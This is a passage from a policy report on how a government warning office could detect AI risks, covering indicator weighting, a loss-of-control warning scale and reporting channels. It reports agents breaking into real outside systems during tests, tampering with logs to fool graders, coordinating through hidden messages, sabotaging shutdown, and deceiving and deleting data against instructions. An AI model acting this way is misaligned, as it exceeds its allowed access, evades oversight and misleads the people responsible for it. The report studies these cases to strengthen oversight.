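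| | A laboratory's research speeds up while it hires fewer researchers | Company managers, recruiters | A few months |
| **Widely available attack capability:** whether to pay for urgent repairs to hospitals, utilities and other services | A closed model completes a simulated attack on a well-defended network | The developer, government testers | As long as open models lag behind, perhaps 6–18 months |
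| | An open-weight model does the same | Anyone who tests it | Days or weeks |
| | Unskilled criminals carry out attacks that used to need experts | Security companies, police | None, because attacks have begun |
| **Theft of a leading model:** whether to cut access, search for intruders and tell allies | Foreign agents approach employees who can reach the model's weights | Company security, counter-intelligence officers | Weeks or months |
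| | Unusual amounts of data leave the servers that hold the weights | The company's security team | Minutes or hours |
| | A rival's new model makes the same odd mistakes as the original | Independent researchers | None, because the model has gone |

The earlier a sign appears, the vaguer it tends to be. A huge building site is an early but vague sign. A downloadable model that can attack a hospital is a clear sign, but by then the hospital has only days to prepare. The office needs both kinds, and it should use the vague ones to decide where to look more closely.

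Intelligence agencies would be the first to see warning signs mainly when those signs involved foreign projects or foreign agents. A purely secret office would therefore do badly on three of the four scenarios unless it had good relations with people outside government.

Theft differs from the other scenarios because it may take only hours and can't be undone once the file is copied, so prevention is more useful than warning. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the US defence law that created the steering committee also requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage. The last sign of theft in the table is also ambiguous. Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish stealing a model's weights from distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers. Either could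 produce a rival model that makes similar mistakes to the original, but only theft means that an intruder may still be inside the company's network.

### Using Bayes' rule to weigh a sign

The office can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, to work out how much weight each indicator on a list deserves. Counting how many indicators have occurred and raising the alarm at some total gives them all the same weight, although some give the office almost no information.

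The analyst begins with a prior for each scenario, which is how likely it seemed before the news. The next step is to estimate a likelihood, meaning how probable the news would be if that scenario were true. The analyst multiplies the two numbers for each scenario, then divides each result by the total of all the results:

P(scenario given evidence) = P(evidence given scenario) × P(scenario) ÷ P(evidence)

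To take an example with invented numbers, an office might consider three scenarios and assign prior probabilities of 0.6 to steady progress, 0.3 to automated AI research, and 0.1 to a stall. It then considers two pieces of evidence separately.

| | Steady progress | Automated AI research | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of rising capital spending | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
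| Probability after seeing it | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Likelihood that a laboratory keeps its best model and most of its computing for internal research | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Probability after seeing it | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

For the second piece of evidence, the products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, which add up to 0.212. The probability of automated research rises from 0.30 to 0.15 / 0.212, or about 0.71, making it the leading explanation. Rising capital spending would probably get far more newspaper coverage, but it raises that probability only from 0.30 to 0.32.

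The two observations differ in diagnosticity, which is how well an observation separates one scenario from another. The simplest measure is the ratio of the observation's likelihoods under the two scenarios. Rising spending is only 1.06 times as likely under automated research as under steady progress (0.95 ÷ 0.9), while the laboratory's behaviour is five times as likely (0.5 ÷ 0.1). An observation with a ratio of one, however dramatic, would not help tell the two scenarios apart.

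A weak indicator can become informative when it fails to appear. With the same numbers, the chance that spending does not rise is 0.1 under steady progress, 0.05 under automated research and 0.4 in a stall. If spending stopped rising, the probability of a stall would increase from 0.10 to 0.35. The office should therefore keep the spending indicator on its list, but note that the useful signal is the absence of a rise.

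### What the numbers can hide

The result depends on the likelihoods, and nobody has a long record of past AI breakthroughs from which to estimate them. The figure of 0.1 for a laboratory keeping its best model under steady progress is especially doubtful. Cass-Beggs and da Mota point out that leading developers may withhold their best systems so that competitors cannot distil them. A company might also be short of computing power or need more time for safety tests. If these ordinary reasons raise the likelihood under steady progress from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of automated research falls from 0.71 to 0.45.

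That is a large change from one adjustment, but the arithmetic is still useful because it helps the office decide what to find out next. Fear of distillation would lead a company to restrict outside access, but it wouldn't explain why the company also moved most of its computing to internal research. So the second half of the indicator, the shift in computing, deserves more effort than the first. Two analysts who disagree about the danger can use the same method to find the likelihood they differ on, which is more productive than arguing over the conclusion.

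Analysts can easily count the same fact twice. Suppose the office hears that a laboratory has kept its best model internal, and a week later hears that the laboratory has postponed a product launch. The second report may be a consequence of the first. If so, an analyst who treats it as new evidence of equal strength would raise the probability of the automated research scenario from 0.71 to 0.93 without having learned anything. Lists of indicators make this mistake more likely, because several items often follow from a single decision.

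The probabilities also cover only the scenarios that somebody wrote down. An unlisted scenario has a prior of zero, so no evidence can raise its probability. The office can reserve some probability for "something else", and suspect that its list is incomplete when it keeps seeing things that are unlikely under every listed scenario. If all the likelihoods are small, one scenario will still come out as the most probable, but it may only be the least bad of several wrong explanations.

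### How indicators fail

Many popular indicators fit more than one scenario. In four of the five futures described by the Government Office for Science, AI writes all or nearly all code by 2030, and in Take-Off it has a substantial advantage over people in software engineering. News that a company's programmers have stopped writing code would therefore do little to help officials distinguish Slow Burn from Take-Off. A fall in the value of AI companies is also ambiguous, because both Slow Burn and Open Frontier include a market correction in 2028. An official who found the fall reassuring would be right in Slow Burn but wrong in Open Frontier, where the fall is caused by cheap open models that attackers can also use.

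Even the month-long task proposed by Negele and colleagues would not distinguish Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy, because both scenarios include AI that can do work taking an experienced person a month or longer. The two differ in whether employers keep people involved in the work and in how many rivals the leading developers have. A government worried about unemployment would therefore learn more from hiring figures for junior staff than from another test of the models. Good safety results can also mislead. Such results would appear if developers had made AI safe, but they could also appear in Take-Off, where the leading system hides its aims so well that fixes only seem to work. This problem is most serious for indicators of loss of control.

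Indicators also become outdated. When most models score close to 100% on a benchmark (a standard test), scores stop rising even if the models keep improving, so an analyst relying on that test could wrongly conclude that AI progress has stalled. The forum's participants were right to prefer practical abilities to academic benchmarks, but measures of those abilities can date quickly too. In a background paper for the September 2025 forum, the Federation of American Scientists reported that leading systems could complete software tasks that take people over two hours, with 50% reliability, and that this length was doubling every seven months. At that pace, it would have reached three or four hours by February 2026, but the Government Office for Science, using figures from the testing organisation METR, puts it at 12 hours.

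METR's measure rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to those 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. If that continued, it would reach a working month, or about 167 hours, in early 2027. With a seven-month doubling time, it would get there in the spring of 2028. A government that planned around the slower trend could have over a year less to prepare than it expected. The Government Office for Science also warns that the figures come from structured tasks with answers that a computer can check, and don't directly measure messier work. An office should therefore give each indicator a review date and have a harder test ready before the current one stops being useful.

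Scenarios also go out of date. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, written in 2023, placed the arrival of AI agents with "startling autonomy" in the late 2020s. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was describing AI systems that already operated with high autonomy, so an office still watching for the first capable agents would have been relying on an outdated scenario.

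Finally, people can game an indicator once they know it matters. The 2023 paper calls it highly likely that the need to attract investors affects what AI companies say, even in private. If a government promised an inspection once a model could complete a month-long project, the developer could divide the project into four week-long ones or stop running the test. A foreign government that had read the list of indicators could tell its best researchers to keep publishing minor papers.

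Keeping the indicators secret would make them harder to fake, but it would also prevent outside experts from pointing out useless ones. It would be better to choose signs that are expensive to fake, as Cold War analysts did when they preferred troop movements to propaganda. A company that gives most of its computing to internal research has to turn away paying customers, so it is unlikely to do this for show. It might still try to hide the change, and the office would then need a source that the company doesn't control, such as the firm that rents it the computers.

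## An indicator set for loss of control, worked through

Few people have tested an indicator list for AI against real events. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, did so in August 2026, six months after publishing its list for loss of control. The list did fairly well because it already included the behaviour that linked that summer's incidents. Its warning levels did worse because careful readers can assign the same evidence to several of them.

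### How the Institute made its list

Between April and October 2025, the Institute held four closed discussions with people from AI companies, safety research groups, universities and policy organisations. It also interviewed researchers and engineers, and drew on its two tabletop exercises. It considered only general-purpose systems, mainly language models and the agents developers build on them, and excluded artificial general intelligence.

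According to the Institute, all seven indicators had appeared somewhere by February 2026, often in experiments. A watch office that adopted the list after that could not treat an indicator's appearance alone as a warning. It would have to track how often and in what settings each behaviour occurs, and which behaviours occur together.

| Indicator | What the AI system does | Example in the February report |
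|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues a goal covertly while appearing to follow its developer's aims | In an experiment, Claude 3 Opus overwrote new instructions to keep its existing goals |
| Manipulation | Picks out and exploits vulnerable people or weakly supervised settings | Models learned to target users who were easy to influence, even when these were only 2% of the total |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs, by lying or leaving things out | GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment |
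| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement, including by hiding errors | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Seeks access, permissions, data or human help beyond what its operators allowed | None |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursues an aim that matched the intended one only in training | A game-playing agent ran to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and ignored the coin |
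| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its safety properties during use | ChatGPT's behaviour changed over time |

The Institute sorted eleven groups of cases by indicator and assigned none of them to unauthorized resource acquisition, although one experiment, in which models tried to copy their own weights to another server, arguably belonged there. That indicator then appeared in all three sets of incidents the following summer, which is some evidence in favour of the list.

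Other entries are weaker. The Institute counts insecure computer code as goal misgeneralization, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Human programmers write insecure code too, and a model fully under control could easily do the same, so this is very weak evidence of loss of control. The evidence for drift is also thin. It includes a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that compared the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT, but differences between versions don't show that a model's safety wears away while people use it.

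The definitions also overlap. If an AI system lies about a mistake, that counts as deception, and also as self-preservation because it hides an error. If it lies to escape oversight, that counts as scheming too. One lie can therefore produce three indicators, which matters because the Institute's warning levels depend partly on how many indicators occur together.

### The warning levels

The scale has six steps. In condensed form, the criteria are:

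| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Several research findings pointing to the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; and/or sporadic behaviour in deployed systems |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators together in the same system or context; and/or once-sporadic behaviour becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
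| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have broken down, corrections fail and there is large-scale harm; and/or a system has successfully pursued misaligned aims on its own, with effects spreading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

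"Production" normally means live use, as opposed to testing, but the Institute does not define it.

The Institute cites Britain's terrorism threat levels and the US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema as precedents. The British levels express how likely an attack is, while the American schema grades individual incidents. The Institute's scale mixes the two, so "Level 2" could describe one event or the general state of the world. In February the Institute took no position on which level the world had reached.

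### Three sets of incidents

The first set of indicators comes from the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI had turned off some of the agents' safeguards for the test. In its *Security incident disclosure*, Hugging Face (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

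OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs reviewed. The earliest of the six dated from April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

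The third set comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. During the exercise, a Claude agent invented identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of resulting harm.

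Two days later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) graded all these incidents together at Level 2, because the behaviour had moved from test environments to real systems and the incidents all pointed to the same indicator. (It gives AISI's total as 17 actions, 15 of them by Mythos 5.) The Institute found unauthorized resource acquisition in every set of incidents. It also listed goal misgeneralization for Hugging Face, because the agents were so fixed on a narrow objective, and deception and manipulation for the most serious British case. Its overall list includes scheming, but it didn't say which incident showed it.

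### How two readers reach different levels

Suppose two officials grade the British case from the Institute's table. The Level 4 entry begins with four items separated by semicolons, and the first official assumes that all four must be met. There have been no widespread production incidents, so she rules out Level 4. She rules out Level 3 because she thinks it is also about products that customers use. The agents were taking part in a test, but they reached real people, so she settles on Level 2, though she could even defend Level 1.

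Her colleague sees "and/or" and concludes that any single item is enough. The Institute found three indicators in this case, and the agent tried to hide what it had done, so he chooses Level 4.

Read literally, the table supports at least Level 3. That level has a separate entry for two or more indicators in the same system or context, and the entry doesn't mention production. By the Institute's own count, both the British case and the Hugging Face intrusion meet this test. The Institute did not discuss the test in August. The short version of the scale at the front of its February report also omits it, so the first official could easily have missed it.

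An older case suggests that the second official's reading is too loose. In 2025 a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The Institute found deception, self-preservation and scheming in the incident, and the harm was measurable. If any one item were enough, this incident would have put the world one step from an emergency. The first official's reading also has a strange result, because an AI system could deceive its operators, hide the evidence and do serious damage without reaching Level 4, provided that such incidents were not yet widespread.

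The words "isolated", "sporadic" and "widespread" leave even more room for disagreement. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. AISI's ten were one in twelve, and nine of them were among its 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. Anthropic's and AISI's rates are not comparable, since AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Still, a scale that uses these words should define the total that incidents are counted against.

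### Should tests count as indications?

The Institute accepts evidence from laboratories as well as from ordinary use. This is reasonable because an office that waited for customers to get hurt would lose most of its lead time. But researchers often design experiments to provoke bad behaviour, so a result may show what a model can do under pressure without showing how often it will do it.

Badly specified tests are harder to interpret. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a mistake this was untrue. Even a model entirely under control might attack a target it believed to be imaginary, so the break-ins alone are weak evidence of a loss of control. Anthropic considers the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model has the wrong aims.

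The models' behaviour after they saw signs that the targets were real is more informative. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 worked out that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. For a grader, the four Opus 4.7 runs deserve much more weight than the other two cases.

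Impossible tasks raise a similar problem. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. This partly excuses the behaviour, but AISI also saw it in runs where the agent had everything it needed. The test at OpenAI had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the intrusion. Some agents noted that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorized, but continued. Operators will also accidentally give AI systems impossible tasks in ordinary work, so it matters that some systems respond by breaking rules.

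All these incidents should therefore count as indications, but a grader should record three settings separately: experiments whose effects stay inside the laboratory, tests that affect outsiders, and ordinary use. The owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's software had not agreed to take part in a test, so incidents in the second category should not be dismissed as "only a test". The grader should also note whether the AI system had good reason to know that it had gone too far.

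### What came out after the grading

The Institute graded the incidents before investigators had published much of the evidence. OpenAI had disclosed only the day before, in a conference talk, that its agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and the Institute listed this collaboration among its open questions. OpenAI reported in a fuller account on 26 August that an internal team had seen some of the messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know about the message board or what it meant. Their repairs unintentionally wiped the board, and the agents built another within days.

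Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to prepare METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings describes efforts over several days to trick the test's scoring system into accepting cheats, including attempts to tamper with logs.

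This evidence makes Level 2 harder to defend. Coordination on that scale fits the Level 3 entry for behaviour that becomes more sophisticated or coordinated. The attempted log tampering might count as strategic concealment, a Level 4 item, though the agents seem to have been trying to fool a scoring program rather than the security staff.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, reported in its newsletter that Meta had found similar break-ins by its own models. It also reported that an agent built with the OpenClaw software had hacked into a gym's administrative system after its user asked it to book a class. The gym case is minor, but it happened in ordinary use. In September, Anthropic described a fourth case of its own, from January. Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts to find all four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find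 four models*.

The Institute does not appear to have published a new grade by early December 2026, though others commented on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it implied that the model had malicious goals of its own. These comments convey alarm, but a minister can't tell from them whether things are worse than they were in the spring.

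### Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control

A different kind of scale would have put the summer's incidents near the bottom. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from Apollo Research, grade events by their consequences. They reviewed 130 publications, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They then defined three degrees:

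- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The other four belong here.

The threshold between the first two categories is $1.4 billion of economic damage. This is an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The paper classes the Replit episode as a deviation, and does not count deviations as loss of control. The known damage from the summer 2026 incidents is far below $1.4 billion, so they would be deviations too.

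Stix and colleagues worry that a loose definition of loss of control will lead people to raise false alarms. Their concern is reasonable. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), one of the Institute's authors describes loss of control as an erosion of oversight that is "already happening", and officials who hear this after every incident may stop listening. But a warning office can't use economic damage as its main measure, because by the time the damage reaches $1.4 billion, the warning is late. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", but they don't identify which ones in their scale.

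Their method also has a technical weakness. They say that events differ in severity and in persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing, but they had no separate data on persistence and used the same cost estimate for both. A warning office would want to know about an AI system that copied itself to hidden computers and then did nothing, but this event would cost almost nothing at first, so it would look like a deviation even if nobody could find the system.

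### Repairing the criteria

The Institute should repair its scale by using persistence, meaning how hard a loss of control is to stop. When an interviewer asked what separates Level 3 from Level 4, Institute author Ritika Verma said it came down to whether people could still reverse the situation. That is much clearer than the table, which mentions reversibility only in a note. But it needs refining, because nobody can take back data that an agent has copied, even after stopping the agent. Stix and colleagues compare persistence to the difficulty of halting a row of falling dominoes, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. A scale for loss of control should measure whether operators can stop the system, and record the damage separately.

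A repaired scale might give each level one test and stop counting indicators. The thresholds here are illustrative:

| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has documented a case |
| 1 | Cases have occurred, but only in experiments that affected nobody outside |
| 2 | A case has affected outsiders, and the operators stopped it at the first attempt |
| 3 | The same behaviour has affected outsiders through systems from two or more developers within a year, or has returned after a first attempt to stop it |
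| 4 | Operators who knew about a case failed to stop it within a week, or could stop it only by shutting down services that people depend on |
| 5 | Operators cannot stop a system, and the damage has passed a national threshold such as $1.4 billion |

The level is the highest one whose test the evidence meets. That puts the experiment with Claude 3 Opus at Level 1 and the Replit episode at Level 2, which seems about right. The summer of 2026 is Level 3, because models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems. It isn't Level 4, because the operators stopped the agents once they understood what was happening, in AISI's case within about an hour of its first alert.

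Before publishing such a scale, an office should ask several people to grade the same past cases independently. If they disagree, the wording needs more work. Each published grade should carry the date of the evidence behind it, so that readers know, for example, that a grade from 6 August did not account for METR's findings.

### What better wording cannot fix

The Institute concedes that loss of control may happen in a way nobody has foreseen. Its list mentions coordination between AI systems only within its definitions of manipulation and deception. Over the summer, hundreds of agents from separate tests pooled their work and adopted one another's goals, which is a mild example of an unforeseen route. AISI saw a smaller version, in which one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Collusion between AI systems should now have its own indicator.

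The Institute also warns that by Level 4, dangerous systems may already be in use on a large scale. Detection was late even at lower levels. AISI's agents misbehaved for up to three days before anyone noticed, OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents had been doing, and Anthropic found its January case in August. Reporting to governments adds further delay. A published level therefore describes the situation weeks or months earlier, and a low level may only mean that nobody has looked.

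The last concession is that AI systems can act faster than people can respond. The agents at Hugging Face averaged nearly three actions a minute, day and night, and no committee could have raised a warning level in time to make a difference. But the Institute noticed that in all the summer's incidents, some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. An inspector could have checked for all three conditions before the tests began. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend looking at where developers use an AI system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, partly because experts don't agree on which abilities would lead to loss of control. For fast-moving incidents, a count of laboratories that run powerful agents under these conditions would give a government more lead time than any of the seven indicators.

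## Getting the information

No government can count those laboratories from outside, so it needs people to let its inspectors in, answer its questions, or tell it things it did not know to ask about. A watch office has six main channels: tests of new models before release, legally required incident reports, voluntary company disclosures, whistleblowers, intelligence on foreign developers, and open sources such as research papers and company accounts. Two disclosures in the autumn of 2026 show how much most of these channels can miss.

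### Testing before release

The newest American channel dates from June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development would be covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order creates no compulsory licence or approval.

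The White House met its August deadline but would not reveal what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

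Semafor described the arrangement as a request for the most powerful models 30 days before release. Under the order's wording, however, the period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be several weeks before the public does. Officials could therefore have well over a month before a public release. But the order says "up to 30 days", so the period could also be as short as a weekend.

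Semafor argues that the reviews' real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, since nobody expects them to certify a model as safe. That is close to the purpose of a warning function. A classified benchmark also has an advantage over public ones because developers cannot easily train a model to do well or badly on questions they have never seen.

The channel has large gaps, though. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens might never qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could decline to take part, and that the review may be too short to identify the risks. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for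 the review, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. Even 90 days would be much too short for hospitals that need a year to replace old software.

A more basic problem is that the review depends on a planned release. A company can use its best model internally for months without planning to release it, and would do so if AI were doing most of its research. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were part of an internal OpenAI test. The framework lets developers approach the government about unfinished models, but it leaves the timing to them.

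The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that, under a separate arrangement, companies have agreed to share models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which looks at misuse and wider security risks as well as cyberattacks. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI promised access before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Access after release is useful because users often find better ways to use a model than its testers did.

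### Intelligence agencies at home and abroad

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(e) orders the director of national intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". The instruction covers everything from chips and data centers to finished applications, along with foreign uses of AI and foreign AI policies that threaten the United States. The State Department must also prepare a strategy for sharing the findings with allies.

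Secret intelligence is most useful for learning the purpose of a foreign project, which satellite photographs rarely reveal. An intercepted message might show that a laboratory has moved its best engineers to a military program. Secret intelligence is less useful for measuring what a model can do. A spy may know that a laboratory is excited about its new model without knowing how it would score on an American test. Intelligence agencies cannot run the model unless they obtain a copy.

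The public text of the memorandum does not assign any agency to monitor American developers in a comparable way. Section 4(c) directs agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies, mainly to protect their technology from theft. These partnerships are voluntary and may include shared threat intelligence and joint tests. Trump also ordered a classified annex, due by early September, so outsiders cannot rule out that such monitoring exists.

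An annex could not override the law, and the law permits little spying on American companies. Executive Order 12333, which has governed US intelligence work since 1981, treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "US person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies may collect information about US persons only for listed purposes and under procedures that the attorney general has approved. They may collect information that is public or that the company agrees to provide, as well as foreign intelligence that happens to concern a company. But inside the country, agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence to learn about the domestic activities of US persons.

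Statutes add limits. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needs a court order to wiretap a US person for intelligence purposes. To get one, it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA any police, subpoena or internal security powers.

The NSA therefore may not tap OpenAI's internal messages just to find out what the next model can do. The FBI could investigate an employee it suspected of working for a foreign government, but anything it learned about the model would be incidental. These limits seem right even for the purpose of warning, because companies that suspected their own government of spying on them would probably stop volunteering information.

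A government can instead order companies to answer questions. President Biden did this in 2023. His Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office. Since then, the main American reporting requirements have come from the states.

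### Compulsory incident reports

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The EU AI Act imposes similar duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services |
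| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Broadly similar events | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, with duties since August 2025 and enforcement since August 2026 | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

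These laws are more useful for recording disasters than for warning of them. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report that foreign spies had copied a leading model's weights if nobody was hurt. The European code is better here, since it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

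SB 53's clause on deception is the most relevant to loss of control, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it and requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could spend weeks disputing whether the summer's incidents met these conditions.

A less noticed part of SB 53 may be more valuable to a watch office. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The duty applies even if no one has been hurt, and it covers unreleased models. The weakness is that the company writes both the assessment and the summary.

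The state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026, members of both parties released a draft federal bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If Congress passed such a law without an equivalent reporting duty, an office that relied on reports to California could lose them.

### Employees and open sources

Employees can report what their company has decided to keep quiet. In June 2024, a group of current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them well enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and much of what worried them was legal. SB 53 partly addresses this complaint by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, and by requiring large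 developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who found something alarming would have to rely on more general laws. In Europe, the AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025.

Whistleblowing works when someone understands a danger and believes that managers are ignoring it. It would have been little help with OpenAI's agents if the team that saw the agents' messages did not understand them. Disgruntled employees can also exaggerate, and honest employees may know only a small part of what happened. A watch office should treat a whistleblower's report as a reason to ask the company precise questions, and should ask several companies at once so that the questions don't identify the source.

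Open sources are cheaper and raise no legal difficulties. Company accounts show spending, job advertisements show priorities, and published papers show which methods researchers are excited about. But the information is often late, and companies choose most of what is published. Open sources are therefore best for checking other channels. For example, if a company reports that it has no plans to automate its research but is advertising fifty jobs in research automation, the office can ask it to explain the discrepancy.

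### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

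In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Almost every channel would have missed this. Nobody was injured and there was no threat of catastrophe, so neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required a report. It does not seem to meet the European definition of a serious incident either. The federal review would probably not have helped, because Haiku is Anthropic's small, inexpensive model. Semafor cites a Politico report that the review would cover only the top products of US developers and exempt lower-cost software. The police had the evidence in their system but no reason to connect one strange message with an AI company.

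Voluntary disclosure was the channel that worked, but it took months. A legal deadline might not have shortened this much, because California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72 hours begin when it determines that one has occurred. If Anthropic took most of the two months to find the tip, even a 24-hour deadline would have saved very little time. A false tip is also minor on its own. It matters to a watch office as one of several cases in which a model got around a restriction, and the office could see that pattern only if Anthropic reported the minor cases too.

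### The cryptographic weaknesses

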